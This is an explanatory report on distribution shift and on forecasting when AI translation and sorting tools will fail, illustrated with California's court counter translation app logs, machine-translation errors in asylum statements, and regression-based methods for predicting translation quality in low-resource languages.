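# Predicting AI failures on unfamiliar inputs, and why it matters in legal settings

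## What distribution shift is and what it means to predict a failure

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test an AI system and the data it receives in use. A translation system that did well on news articles may be used to translate handwritten asylum statements. A program that sorts court filings may stay in use after a legislature has rewritten the rules its categories are based on. In either case, the error rate can rise while the output looks the same, and such errors have harmed people in court and asylum cases. Researchers therefore try to predict these failures before anyone relies on the output.

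Source data are the data on which developers trained or tested a system, and for which they have labels. A label is the correct answer for a single input, and it comes from a qualified person or from a later event, such as a court's ruling. Target data are the data that the system receives in use, usually without labels.

### Why a test score holds only for similar data

In a made-up example, a court office receives 1,000 letters a month in Spanish, Dari (the Persian of Afghanistan) and Mam (a Mayan language of Guatemala). One AI tool sorts the letters by subject, such as a change of address, a request to postpone a hearing or new evidence. Another translates them into English. Before buying the translator, the office tried it on 1,000 old letters, of which 900 were in Spanish, 80 in Dari and 20 in Mam. Bilingual reviewers checked the translations for critical errors, meaning errors that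 could change what a person does or what an authority decides. They found at least one in 18 of the Spanish letters, 8 of the Dari letters and 6 of the Mam letters, for an overall error rate of 3.2% (32 of 1,000 letters).

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that a score on held-out source data is a valid estimate of performance on new cases only while those cases come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case turns up as often as it did in the test. Similarly, an opinion poll of one town gives a fair estimate for that town but may be far off for the next one.

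Let x be an input, y its label and f(x) the system's output, and let p(x, y) be the frequency with which each pair of input and label occurs. The error rate is the share of cases, weighted by p(x, y), in which f(x) ≠ y. The 3.2% therefore depends on both the translator and that particular pile of old letters. Because f usually stays fixed after training, a lasting change in a working system's performance can only come from a change in p, as Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*.

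### Four kinds of shift

The frequency p(x, y) factors in two ways. It equals p(x), how often each input occurs, times p(y|x), how likely each answer is to be right for a given input. It also equals p(y), how often each answer occurs, times p(x|y), how often each input occurs among those with a given answer. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, uses these factors to define the main kinds of shift.

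In covariate shift, the inputs (which statisticians call "covariates") change, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. Suppose lawyers typed most of the old letters in the court office, while most new ones are phone photographs of handwritten pages from people without a lawyer. A clerk would still file a request to postpone a hearing under the same heading. The sorting tool may misfile it because handwriting and informal phrasing were rare in its source data.

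In label shift, the correct answers change in frequency, but the inputs that belong to each answer look the same as before. Suppose the sorting tool misfiles 20% of requests to postpone and 5% of everything else. When requests to postpone make up 10% of the mail, the tool's overall error rate is 6.5%. If a rail strike raises their share to 40%, the error rate rises to 11%, even though no letter has become harder to read.

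Concept shift means that the right answer for the same input changes, and in law this happens whenever a legislature amends a statute. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a test of language models on Thai law, gives a real example. An insured woman died leaving no spouse, children, parents or named beneficiary, and her sister claimed the old-age lump sum from the Social Security Fund. Thailand's Supreme Court ruled against the sister in 2014 because the section then in force did not list siblings among the heirs. The 2015 text does list them, so the same facts now lead to the opposite answer. Such changes are common in Thai law. Of 156,650 decisions from four Thai courts, 50.7% cite at least one provision that the legislature has since amended or repealed.

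*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind of shift for any system that learns from examples, because the change happens outside the data it learned from. Experiments on legal models support this. In *LawShift*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested five models that predict case outcomes on 31 types of statutory change and found serious weaknesses in how the models' predictions responded. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a Taiwanese test set, attributes those failures to outdated legal concepts from the training data.

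Subpopulation shift is a change in the mix of groups, with nothing changing inside any group. Suppose that next month's mail consists of 600 letters in Spanish, 250 in Dari and 150 in Mam, and that the translator errs as often in each language as it did in the test: 2%, 10% and 30%. The expected number of letters with a critical error is 12 + 25 + 45 = 82, or 8.2%. To see where the rise of five percentage points comes from, multiply the change in each group's share by that group's error rate:

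(−0.30 × 2%) + (0.17 × 10%) + (0.13 × 30%) = −0.6 + 1.7 + 3.9 = 5.0 points.

The effect on the overall error rate thus depends on how far the groups' shares move, in which direction, and how much the groups' error rates differ. A proposition in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) states this in general form. If the share of Spanish letters had grown instead, the error rate would have fallen. The error rate on the Mam letters was 30% from the beginning, but there were too few of them to move the average. *ProME* (2026), a paper on training models that work well for every group, also notes that average accuracy can hide failure in a rare group.

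Real shifts usually combine more than one kind. Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, trained four language models to predict from the facts of Ukrainian civil and commercial cases whether the court had granted, partly granted or dismissed the claim. Models trained on decisions from 2008–2013 scored 11 to 27 points lower, out of 100, on decisions from 2022–2026 than on decisions from their own period. Ovcharov attributes the drop to new law after the Russian invasion. That is probably part of the cause, but the mix of outcomes in the data also differed between the two periods. Two of the models trained on the wartime decisions scored higher on the pre-war cases than on cases from their own period, which is unlikely to result from a change in the right answers alone. (Some scores differ between the preprint's tables, so the exact figures may be unreliable.)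 It is also impossible to tell from a pile of new, unlabeled letters which kind of shift has occurred, so every estimate of an error rate without labels rests on an assumption.

### "Out-of-distribution" when the training data is secret

An out-of-distribution input is an input of a kind that is rare or absent in the source data. This definition is easy to apply for someone who can inspect those data, but the buyer of a commercial language model cannot. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose about their main models. The average was about 41 points out of 100, and training data was among the subjects on which the companies disclosed least. No company adequately explained how far its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported scores. The overlap matters to a buyer because a good score on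 documents that were already in the training data is weak evidence of how the model will perform on new ones.

Training also happens in stages, each with its own data. Developers first train a model on a lot of general text, then on examples of instructions with good responses, then on further material such as people's preferences between answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, argue that an input can resemble the data from one stage but not the data from another. For instance, a model's general text might include some Mam, while its instruction examples include no requests to translate from Mam.

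Making certain that an input is new to a model takes some effort. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on machine-written stories, which were expected to contain no spelling mistakes, and then added spelling mistakes to create new inputs. Many studies of large models simply assume a shift. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language processing, found that the share of such studies was growing and suggested that the main reason was large, often unpublished training collections.

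So for someone who must approve or refuse a tool, "out-of-distribution" can only mean unlike anything the tool was tested on. The court office can compare a new letter with its 1,000 test letters but not with the vendor's training text. A photographed, handwritten letter in Mam is out-of-distribution even if the vendor's training data included thousands of such letters, because nobody at the office has evidence of how the translator handles one.

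### How a translation model produces text

A translation model turns the source text into numbers, then writes its output piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, given the source text and the words it has already produced. The software adds a likely candidate to the output and repeats the step until the model produces an end marker. Dedicated translation systems use one network component for the source text (the encoder) and another for the output (the decoder), while a large language model uses a single network for both. In both designs the probabilities depend on the source sentence and the patterns of the output language. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes the decoder as a language model of the output language, conditioned on the source. If the source contributes little to a translation into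 English, because a word is rare or the training data held hardly any text in the source language, the patterns of English are still enough to produce a well-formed sentence.

Older statistical translation systems were clumsier than neural ones but left out less of the source. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained both types on one kind of text and tested them on others. The neural systems did worse in almost every pairing, sometimes by a wide margin. In *Salute the Classic*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with Llama 2, a language model now several generations old. A version trained on German–English medical texts translated *Tatort*, the scene of a crime, as "the scene of the accident". A version trained on translations of the Koran dropped the crime scene and produced "If you do not, you will not be able to help her". Both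 translations are good English, and a reader without German has no reason to doubt either. Fluent output whose content is not in the source text is called translation hallucination. Current models are much stronger than Llama 2, but they still generate text step by step, and *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023) suggests that taking many steps may worsen the decline on unfamiliar input.

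The risk is greatest for a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text, and especially little translated text, for training. The number of speakers does not determine whether a language is low-resource, and there is no agreed threshold for how little text qualifies. The label also depends on the model. Pang and colleagues counted translation from English into Chinese and Hebrew among their low-resource tasks because English dominated Llama 2's training text. Among the court office's languages, Spanish has abundant text of both kinds, Dari has much less, and Mam has very little.

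### Three predictions, and two tasks that resemble them

"Predicting a failure" can mean three things. Before the court office uses its translator, it may want to forecast which languages and document types will go wrong, to decide whether the tool should handle letters in Mam at all. Once the month's mail is in, the office may want to know what share of the translations are wrong. Estimating that share without labels is called accuracy estimation. A clerk with one translated letter wants to know whether that letter is wrong. Quality estimation scores a single translation without a human translation for comparison, and some tools also flag words that look doubtful.

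A method can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others. The clerk could have an accurate estimate that 45 of the 150 Mam letters contain a critical error and still not know which 45. A quality score might correctly rank the worst letters first but still not give an error rate, since a score of 0.7 need not mean that 70% of letters with that score are sound.

Predicting the translator's failures leaves the model unchanged but changes what people do with its output, whereas work on robustness changes the model so that it makes fewer errors under shift. In *ODP-Bench*, a comparison of methods for accuracy estimation, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) justify studying the subject by arguing that methods for making models robust have brought no substantial gain. They conclude that it is useful to find out where existing models work well, and elsewhere to avoid them or pair them with people.

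Shift detection is a different task, in which a detector compares new inputs with old ones and raises an alarm when they differ. According to Kivimäki and colleagues, operators without labels have long monitored their data this way, hoping that a change in the inputs would signal a change in performance. Often it does not, and the operator then retrains a system that was working. The Thai study includes an example of a harmless change. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 models either the statute text in force on the day of a decision or today's text. With today's text, the models scored an average of 0.45 points lower out of 10 on the 428 questions where the legislature had changed the rule itself, but no lower on the 331 questions where it had changed only the wording.

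A detector can raise a false alarm or miss a failure. If a Spanish law firm redesigns its letterhead, the court office's detector may raise an alarm even though the sorting tool still files every letter correctly. But when a new procedural rule sends all requests to postpone to a different desk, the letters look the same as before, so the detector raises no alarm and the tool misfiles every request.

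## What undetected failures have cost in courts and asylum cases

California's state courts ran a translation app at their public counters for almost five years. Its errors became public only in August 2026, after the courts had stopped using it. The app, called the CA Courts Translator, let a clerk and a member of the public each speak or type in their own language. It transcribed any speech, translated the text and showed the result to the other person. The courts kept logs, so outsiders can see what went into the system, what came out and what people did next.

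### How California tested the app

The Judicial Council of California's *Voice-to-Text Language Services Outside the Courtroom* (2020) describes a test that the council, which makes policy for the state's courts, ran before the launch. A working group recorded four scripts of typical counter conversations in English and Spanish and ran the recordings through products from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Members scored each product's transcription from 0 to 5, then its translation on a similar scale. A 4 meant that every word was right but the meaning in context was imperfect. Google and Amazon both averaged 3.8 for transcription, and Google had the highest translation average, 4.0. The group recommended a pilot with the highest-scoring vendor, focused on English and Spanish.

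The group passed only perfect transcriptions on to the translation test to keep the two scores separate. This helps show which component is at fault, but it means the 4.0 applies only to clean text. At a counter, the translator has to work with whatever the speech recognizer has written. Suppose the recognizer gets 80 of 100 messages right and the translator gets 90% of those right. Then only 72 messages come through both steps without an error, although the translation test alone would show 90%.

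The scripts also covered a narrow range of topics. They dealt with family disputes, an eviction and restraining orders, but none mentioned a traffic ticket or drunk driving. Several of the errors discovered later were in conversations about traffic cases.

According to slides in the Judicial Council of California's *Notice and Agenda of Open Meeting* (2025), the app launched in July 2021 and 28 courts had access to it. Legal aid groups date it to about 2020 and count at least 32 county courts. It offered more than 130 languages and dialects, using a customized Google model for Spanish and Google's standard model for the rest. A specialist reviewed only the Spanish exchanges to help improve the app. The council intended it for short, simple exchanges when no other language help was reasonably available. But in a staff survey, courts reported using it for evictions, guardianship and criminal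 matters, and San Benito listed the courtroom "for emergency use only".

### What the logs contain

*Language Access in California Courts* (2026), a letter to the council from the nonprofit law firm California Rural Legal Assistance and 34 other organizations, made the logs public. Legal aid advocates had begun requesting records from the council and 13 county courts in December 2023. The signatories oppose machine translation without human review, and they chose the examples, so readers can't use the letter to estimate how often the app failed. But its exhibits reproduce whole pages of the logs, with times, which in several cases show what happened after the error.

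In one exchange, a Spanish speaker used the microphone to ask for the final document in a DUI (driving under the influence) case. The speech recognizer wrote "DIU hay", which sounds much like the English letters D-U-I when read aloud in Spanish. DIU is the Spanish abbreviation for an intrauterine device, so the clerk read "I have an IUD". The translator had correctly translated the recognizer's mistaken text. The speaker had used an English legal abbreviation in a Spanish sentence, as bilingual people often do, so the input differed from standard written Spanish.

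The same person said they needed the document because they were "en trámite de papeles", which the app translated literally as "I am in the process of paperwork". The translation lost the phrase's meaning among immigrants, which in this context was more than likely a reference to an immigration case. A spelling check would have found nothing unusual, because every word was standard Spanish. The clerk also had little reason to ask about the English phrase, since nearly everyone at a court counter has some paperwork in progress. The clerk asked whether the person wanted copies of their records and said that the court had no new case for them. California Rural Legal Assistance concludes that the person probably left with wrong information.

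In December 2021, another person typed that they could not get a driver's license yet because they had a "diguay", which is again DUI, spelled as a Spanish speaker hears it. The message also used "q" for *que* and "x" for *por*, and the person's next message began with "Asta" for *hasta*. Such spellings are common in text messages but rare in edited text. The app left "diguay" untranslated and rendered the next message, which meant "not until after three months", as "Up after 3 months". The clerk then asked for the license by a certain date, and the person agreed to try. The published log omits the date, so readers cannot tell whether the person had agreed to something they could not do. The untranslated word was at least a visible warning, but the clerk did not ask what it meant.

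Clerks' speech also caused errors. In January 2022, a clerk was explaining a form to someone with a $700 fine when the speech recognizer produced "Sting the judge to reduce a fever", which the app translated faithfully into Spanish. The letter describes this as an incomprehensible instruction about a form that may be a person's only chance of relief. According to the log, 18 seconds later the clerk told the person to "ask the judge to reduce the fine", and the app translated that correctly.

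In the app's translation, a Punjabi speaker who had just heard a price of $2,000 seemed to answer "I have so much money". About half a minute later the app produced "I have no money", and the clerk's next message shows that the clerk understood. When a Spanish speaker asking about a restraining order said they would be afraid "si me hace algo", the app translated this as "If you do something to me". Spanish often leaves out the subject, and *hace* can go with "he", "she" or a polite "you". The clerk still told the person to contact the police, so the wrong pronoun may have done no harm.

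In these conversations, people could correct an error because one of them noticed something odd while they were still talking. In November 2023 a clerk used the app to explain a plea of "no contest", in which a defendant accepts a conviction without admitting guilt. The app's Spanish translation meant that there was no competition. It was grammatical, and someone who did not know the American legal term might not have realized that anything was missing.

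Noticing a problem did not always help either. In August 2021 the app turned someone's speech into "Honda navi" and then "Not alive handanovic", possibly because it was set to the wrong language. The clerk told the person they were not making sense and ended the conversation with "We're done", so nobody learned why the person had come.

### Why the courts' own checks found so little

The staff survey in the exhibits asked people to rate the app's quality and accuracy, and 14 of the 18 responses were 7 or higher out of 10. One of the 10s came from a respondent whose office had not used the app yet. A respondent in Lassen County gave it a 7 but commented that it "completely butchers" what people say into the microphone. Another in Santa Barbara also gave it a 7 and wrote that the words were not accurate. These ratings probably reflect how useful the app seemed more than how accurate it was,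 since a clerk who does not read Punjabi cannot judge a translation into Punjabi.

Complaints were a weak check on translation errors, because a person who has received a fluent but wrong translation does not know there is anything to complain about. The Judicial Council of California's *Notice and Agenda of Open Electronic Meeting* (2026) includes an annual survey, answered by 54 courts, that found fewer than ten complaints about language access statewide. The presentation linked a fall in complaints about interpreter availability to successful recruitment, which may be right, but those complaints do not measure whether translations were accurate.

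Reviewing the logs could have been a better check. The Judicial Council's 2020 report had recommended saving the conversations and studying them for omissions and other recurring errors. But review was limited to Spanish, so nobody checked the Punjabi or Arabic exchanges in the same way. Errors from 2021 became public five years later, when it was nearly impossible to find the people involved. The courts stopped using the app in April 2026, according to the advocates' letter, which gives no reason.

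How much harm the app did is unknown. According to California Rural Legal Assistance's *Advocates warn about California courts testing unproven technologies on vulnerable residents* (2026), errors of this kind cause people to miss court dates and lose chances to reduce fines. That is plausible, but the document does not trace any such loss to a particular exchange with the app. The logs show that the app gave people wrong information and that some of it went uncorrected.

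### Asylum cases: when a pronoun decides credibility

Asylum cases show more clearly the harm one error can do, although the evidence comes from interviews with translators. Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) describes a Pashto-speaking woman who had fled Afghanistan. In her first interviews, she said she had been alone during a particular event. Her written application seemed to mention other people, and a US court denied her claim because the two accounts did not match. Uma Mirkhail, a translator with the volunteer network Respond Crisis Translation, reviewed the documents in 2020 and found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we" in the written statement.

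Mirkhail is the only source for this account. The article does not name the tool, quote the ruling or report what happened to the woman afterwards. The error she describes is small, and it is easy to see why nobody caught it. A sentence can be correct English with either "we" or "I". The judge could not compare the statement with the Pashto, and an applicant who does not read English cannot check her application. When the contradiction came up, the obvious explanation was that the woman had changed her story.

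A clerk at a court counter who reads that someone has "so much money" can ask again, but a written asylum statement may sit in a file for months before anyone compares it with an interview, and by then the reader is looking for inconsistencies. Ariel Koren, founder of Respond Crisis Translation, told Rest of World that small technicalities often cause problems for asylum applications.

Longer statements carry more risk. If a translation tool changes an important fact in 2% of sentences, and errors in different sentences are independent, the chance that a 60-sentence statement contains no such change is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. About 70% of such statements would therefore contain at least one changed fact, which could leave the applicant with a false inconsistency to explain.

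In a second case, a Brazilian man who cannot read or write prepared his asylum papers in immigration detention in California by speaking Portuguese into a tablet with a translation app. Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, interviewed him under the name Carlos. Samara Zuza, who later worked on his case as a translator, found wrong names for his city and state and sentences with their meaning reversed, but the form had already gone to the court. She thinks the errors led the court to reject his first attempts to get released, though the article does not give the court's reasons. Carlos spent six months in detention. Since Portuguese has plenty of digital text, the dictated speech may have caused the errors.

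There is no reliable figure for how often this happens. The 40% figure that has circulated for Afghan asylum cases is one translator's estimate. Koren told Context that a translator in her group estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. In Rest of World, Muhammed Yaseen of the same group instead predicted that at least 40% of asylum decisions would be wrong if people relied on machines. Neither article explains how the translator arrived at the number. Even if the first estimate is correct, cases that reach a crisis translation group are likely to be worse than average.

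It is also unknown how much officials use machine translation. Both articles mention a 2019 report by the news outlet ProPublica that US immigration officials were told to use Google Translate when vetting people's social media. Translation companies with federal immigration contracts advertise machine translation, but this does not show which agencies use it or for what. It is unclear who ran the tool in the Pashto case, but Carlos used the app himself, so an agency that banned machine translation in its own offices would still receive machine-translated statements from applicants and their helpers.

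### How people judge translations they cannot check

These cases suggest that people rely on a translation because they have no way to test it. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) supports this with an experiment at a language museum in Washington, D.C., where 452 visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item. In each of four rounds, they saw a short Spanish message about a place she had been, with an English translation. They rated the translation, chose which of two pictures showed the place and said how confident they were. Then they learned whether they had chosen correctly.

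The translations were correct in the first and last rounds and contained errors in the middle two. The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to one of three kinds of error: clumsy English that did not affect the choice of picture, a wrong meaning that also did not affect it, or a wrong meaning that pointed to the wrong picture. In one message, for example, the woman said she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages. The translation began "Write letters and signs", which fitted a wall of handwritten notes better than the decorated floor she meant.

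The 36 visitors with good Spanish noticed all three kinds of error. The 353 who knew some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not wrong meanings. The 63 who knew no Spanish noticed none of the errors, even though English speakers had recognized the clumsy sentences as faulty when the researchers prepared the test. Misleading translations also led people with little or no Spanish to choose the wrong picture more often. In the statistical model, the odds of a correct choice were about one-ninth as high with a misleading translation as with a correct one (a main effect of −2.18 in log-odds), though the effect varied with people's Spanish.

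Xiao and colleagues found that many visitors who did not know Spanish used a doubtful translation even though they did not assume it was right. They had no strategy for assessing it and nothing else to go on. A warning that machine translation makes mistakes would probably not have helped them much, because they still would not have known which translation was wrong. Seeing the effects of an error did make people reconsider using the tool, but the experiment showed them those effects within seconds, and a judge may never learn of an error.

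The experiment used invented messages, one pair of fairly similar languages and a task with nothing at stake. A judge has more time than a museum visitor and more reason to be careful. But the visitors could see the Spanish next to the English, and the two languages share many words. Most US judges would get less help from an original in Pashto. It seems safe to conclude that careful reading of the English alone will miss many errors of meaning, but the size of the effect in a courtroom is unknown.

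There seems to be no comparable survey of how far lawyers or judges trust machine translation. The surveys discussed in *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (Biel, 2026) asked translators. In a 2023 survey of 474 people at 24 institutions, about 80% used machine translation for legal texts. In a sample of 32 freelance translators in the UK, 41% did. These translators generally treat the output as a suggestion and are especially selective with binding documents. They can also check it because they know both languages, so we can infer little from their habits about what a lawyer who can't check the translation would do with it.

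Biel argues that newer systems can make checking harder, because their idiomatic text creates an "illusion of quality" that hides inaccuracies. An office that replaces an old tool with a better model will probably get fewer errors, but its staff may find fewer of those that remain.

### If the alternative is no translation

Without the app, people at those counters might have had no interpreter, because courts reserve interpreters mainly for hearings and people come to the counter without an appointment. California has nearly 6.4 million residents with limited English, according to the American Translators Association's *Judicial Council to Continue Efforts to Improve the Availability of Court Interpreters* (2025), and its residents speak more than 200 languages. Of the 31 courts recruiting interpreters in the Judicial Council's latest survey, 30 had a vacancy for Spanish, the state's most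 common language after English.

Courts may be unable to find an interpreter who speaks both English and a particular Indigenous language. amNewYork's *New York courts grapple with shortage of interpreters* describes a case in which one interpreter worked between English and Spanish and a second between Spanish and an Indigenous language. Interpreting in two steps takes longer, and errors can occur at either step.

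The advocates' own letter provides some of the best evidence for this side. In Yuba County, a court office gave a Dari-speaking survivor of domestic violence restraining order forms in English and told her to use Google Translate. Staff in Santa Barbara told speakers of Mixteco, an Indigenous language of Mexico, to bring their own interpreters. Relatives who interpret may not know legal terms, and someone may not want to describe abuse in front of them. Court staff in focus groups about the app all valued being able to help people immediately when no bilingual colleague was there. The logs also contain many correct translations, including one of a message that the court would mail the judge's decision and needed at least three weeks.

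However, courts could already call a certified telephone interpreter for $1.49 to $1.99 a minute, or about $15 to $20 for ten minutes, according to a commission whose 2017 proposal led to the app. The commission added that the technology might replace such services and their costs. In the later staff survey, 10 of the 18 respondents said they also used a telephone interpreting line. Those offices had an alternative to the app other than "no translation at all", at least in the languages the line covered. An argument from scarcity is much weaker there than for a language with no interpreter available.

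The shortage of interpreters justifies using an imperfect tool for short exchanges in which either person can ask again and a mistake would do little harm, such as finding the right room. It does not justify putting an unchecked translation into an asylum file, where the applicant may have no chance to correct it. Nor does it make a tool suitable for a language in which nobody has tested it. For example, a lack of Punjabi interpreters is a good reason to want a Punjabi translation app, but it doesn't show that a particular app works.

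Courts can also have translators, who are scarce, check a tool's work. According to the National Center for State Courts' *Navigating AI in court translation*, the Orange County court customized a Microsoft translation tool for court documents, starting with Spanish and Vietnamese, and hired certified translators and interpreters for the project. Few courts could do this for every language.

Knowing in advance where a tool is likely to fail becomes more valuable when there are too few people to check everything. In the made-up court office, next month's 1,000 letters will contain about 82 translations with a critical error, 45 of them among the 150 letters in Mam. If the office has time to check only 150 letters and picks them at random, it can expect to find about 12 of the errors. If it knows that the tool often fails on Mam, and can find someone who reads the language, checking the 150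 Mam letters instead could find all 45.

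## Forecasting which languages and document types will fail

The court office could have guessed that its translator would struggle with Mam before trying it on any letters, because published scores are low for languages with so little translated text. To make such a forecast, the office needs test scores from similar languages and documents, and a description of what it plans to translate. The forecast can show which uses to test first and which to hold back until someone has tested them, but not how many letters will have a critical error.

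### Describing the intended use

The office first lists each planned use by language, dialect, script, subject, register (how formal the language is), speech or writing, and direction of translation. It then looks for a test that matches each combination and marks those that have none. California's courts, which tested products for their app only in English and Spanish, would have had to mark nearly every language the app offered.

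The name of a language is often too broad a category for forecasting failures. In *Omnilingual MT*, which presents Meta's translation models for more than 1,600 languages, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) note that text in a dialect of Arabic is sometimes labeled only "Arabic". They count each combination of language and script separately, and they suspect that rare scripts explain some of the poor results among languages with plenty of translated text. The office should therefore ask whether a vendor's score for "Persian" comes from tests on Dari or on Iranian Persian.

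Spelling and grammar can vary within one language. Most writers of Mizo, a language of northeast India, leave out the accents on its vowels. *Towards English–Mizo Legal Machine Translation* (Singh, Boyshana and colleagues, 2026) found 159 words spelled both with and without the accent in a collection of translated court judgments. *Predicting Machine Translation Performance on Low-Resource Languages* (Khiu, Toossi and colleagues, 2024) mentions that spoken Sinhala follows different grammatical rules from written Sinhala. A test on Sinhala documents is therefore weak evidence of how well a system will handle a dictated statement.

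Translation direction matters because a model can often translate a language into usable English even when it cannot write a usable sentence in that language. Alastruey and colleagues found this pattern in many of the models they compared. For the court office, reading a letter in Mam and replying in Mam are therefore separate uses. Replies also have to supply information that English leaves out. English uses "you" for one person or several, formally or informally, but many languages require a choice.

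The office's list might begin like this (the last column is part of the made-up example):

| Planned use | Script and form | Direction | What existing tests cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish letters from lawyers | Latin script, typed, formal | Into English | Edited text, including legal text |
| Spanish letters from people without a lawyer | Latin script, photographed handwriting, informal | Into English | Edited text; **no test** with handwriting |
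| Dari letters | Arabic script, photographed handwriting | Into English | Persian of Iran; **no test** of Dari letters |
| Mam letters | Latin script, variable spelling, regional variety unknown | Into English | General sentences; **no test** of letters |
| Replies in Mam | Latin script, typed, formal | From English | General sentences; **no test** of legal text |

A missing test does not mean that the tool will fail, only that the office would be relying on a forecast.

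### How past scores become a forecast

The second step is to estimate quality for an untested combination from combinations with known scores. The usual method is regression, which fits a formula to past results and then applies it to a new case. Anugraha, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *ProxyLM*, write the score y of a translation model as

y = f(M, D, D′, Lₛ, Lₜ),

where M is the model, D its training data, D′ the test data, Lₛ the source language and Lₜ the target language. Nobody knows f, so the forecaster collects past scores and fits an approximation g:

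ŷ = g(Φ(D, D′), Ψ(Lₛ, Lₜ)).

Φ stands for measurements of the data, such as the size of the training corpus and how closely it resembles the test text. Ψ stands for distances between the two languages in grammar, sounds, ancestry and geography, which researchers take from a public database of the world's languages. In its simplest form, g is a weighted sum:

ŷ = β₀ + β₁ · corpus size + β₂ · difference in domain + β₃ · language distance.

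Fitting finds the weights that bring the predicted scores closest to the known ones. The forecaster then enters a new combination's measurements into the formula to predict its score.

In most of this research, y is a BLEU score or a variant of it. BLEU measures how many words and short word sequences a machine translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The variant spBLEU uses word fragments, which makes it easier to apply to many languages. Researchers report forecast errors as the root-mean-square error, which they calculate by squaring each miss, averaging the squares and taking the square root. An error of 5 means the forecast typically misses by about five points, with large misses counting more than small ones.

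"Domain" here means the kind of text, by topic and genre. One measure of the difference between two domains is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs in two collections. Let P(w) be the share of word w in the training text, Q(w) its share in the new text and M(w) the average of the two. Then

JSD(P‖Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w)/M(w)].

The divergence is 0 if every word is equally frequent in both collections and 1 if they have no words in common. Suppose that half the words in the training text are "court" and half are "hearing", while in the new letters half are "hearing" and half are "mother". The average frequencies are ¼ for "court", ½ for "hearing" and ¼ for "mother". Each of the two sums is ½ · log₂2 + ½ · log₂1 = ½, so the divergence, which is their average, is also ½.

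The office could compute this from untranslated letters, because the formula uses only word counts. The comparison also requires the vendor's training text, which vendors rarely publish. The office could instead compare its letters with the public test set behind a vendor's advertised score, to estimate how well that score is likely to apply to them. With only a few letters in Mam, the result would be unreliable, because small samples differ in vocabulary by chance and inconsistent spelling makes one word count as two.

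### The evidence for domain similarity

Khiu and colleagues tested whether these measurements predict scores for low-resource languages. They used data from earlier experiments with mBART, a multilingual model that researchers had trained further on translations from English into Kannada, Gujarati, Hindi, Sinhala or Tamil. Each added training set contained 1,000 to 50,000 sentence pairs from either the Bible or official text (Sri Lankan government documents or news from the website of India's prime minister). The experimenters tested each version of the model on Bible text, official text and a general collection.

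For Sinhala, scores depended heavily on whether the model was trained and tested on the same kind of text. After training on 25,000 pairs of government text, the model scored 47.0 spBLEU on government text, 11.3 on the general collection and 1.2 on the Bible. After training on 25,000 pairs from the Bible, it scored 38.5 on the Bible and 0.9 on government text. With only 1,000 pairs of government text, it scored 21.7 on government text, far higher than with 25 times as many pairs from the Bible.

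Across all the experiments, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between training and test text had a correlation of −0.92 with the score, so the score fell as the texts became less alike. Corpus size had a correlation of 0.25, and none of the six measures of language distance had one stronger than 0.09. A cubic curve using only the divergence predicted scores with an error of 5.4 points, and adding corpus size and the language distances lowered the error to 4.2.

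Corpus size became a much better predictor when Khiu and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each pairing of training and test text, which cut the error from about 13 points to 2.3. More training text helped, but how much it helped depended on the kind of text.

The study's design partly explains why domain appeared to matter so much more than language. The experiments compared scripture with government text, which are about as different as two domains can be. The languages were all South Asian and at similar distances from English, so language distance could have little effect on the results. Khiu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also found that scores varied widely when the training and test text were similar, so similarity does not guarantee a good translation. It is safer to conclude that a large difference in domain can ruin a translation than that domain generally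 matters more than language.

They checked the forecasts by repeatedly fitting the formula to nine-tenths of the results and predicting the remaining tenth, but all five languages could appear in both parts. An office that wants a forecast for Mam needs to know how accurate the method is for a language with no scores.

### Forecasts for languages left out of the fit

Anugraha and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Khiu's, ran this harder test. They collected scores for two larger translation models, M2M100 and NLLB, on translations between English and 50 other languages. They then left out one language at a time, fitted the formula to the others and predicted the left-out language's scores.

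The curves from the earlier study predicted poorly. The quadratic version had an error of 15.6 points for M2M100 and 43.0 for NLLB, and the cubic version had an error of 236 points for NLLB, on a 100-point scale. A cubic curve can fit the known points closely but rise or fall sharply just outside their range, and new languages often lie outside it. A more cautious method based on decision trees, using the same kinds of measurements, had errors of 9.2 and 12.9 points. For many low-resource languages, an error of that size would be larger than the score itself.

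The *ProxyLM* method also uses the scores of other, mostly smaller models on the same language and test text. These "proxy" models take little compute to run, and if several of them do badly on a language, the larger model probably will too. With all the proxies, the forecast errors fell to 3.7 points for M2M100 and 4.9 for NLLB. In a separate test on languages absent from M2M100's original training data, the error was 4.5 points, compared with 8.3 for the best forecast without proxies.

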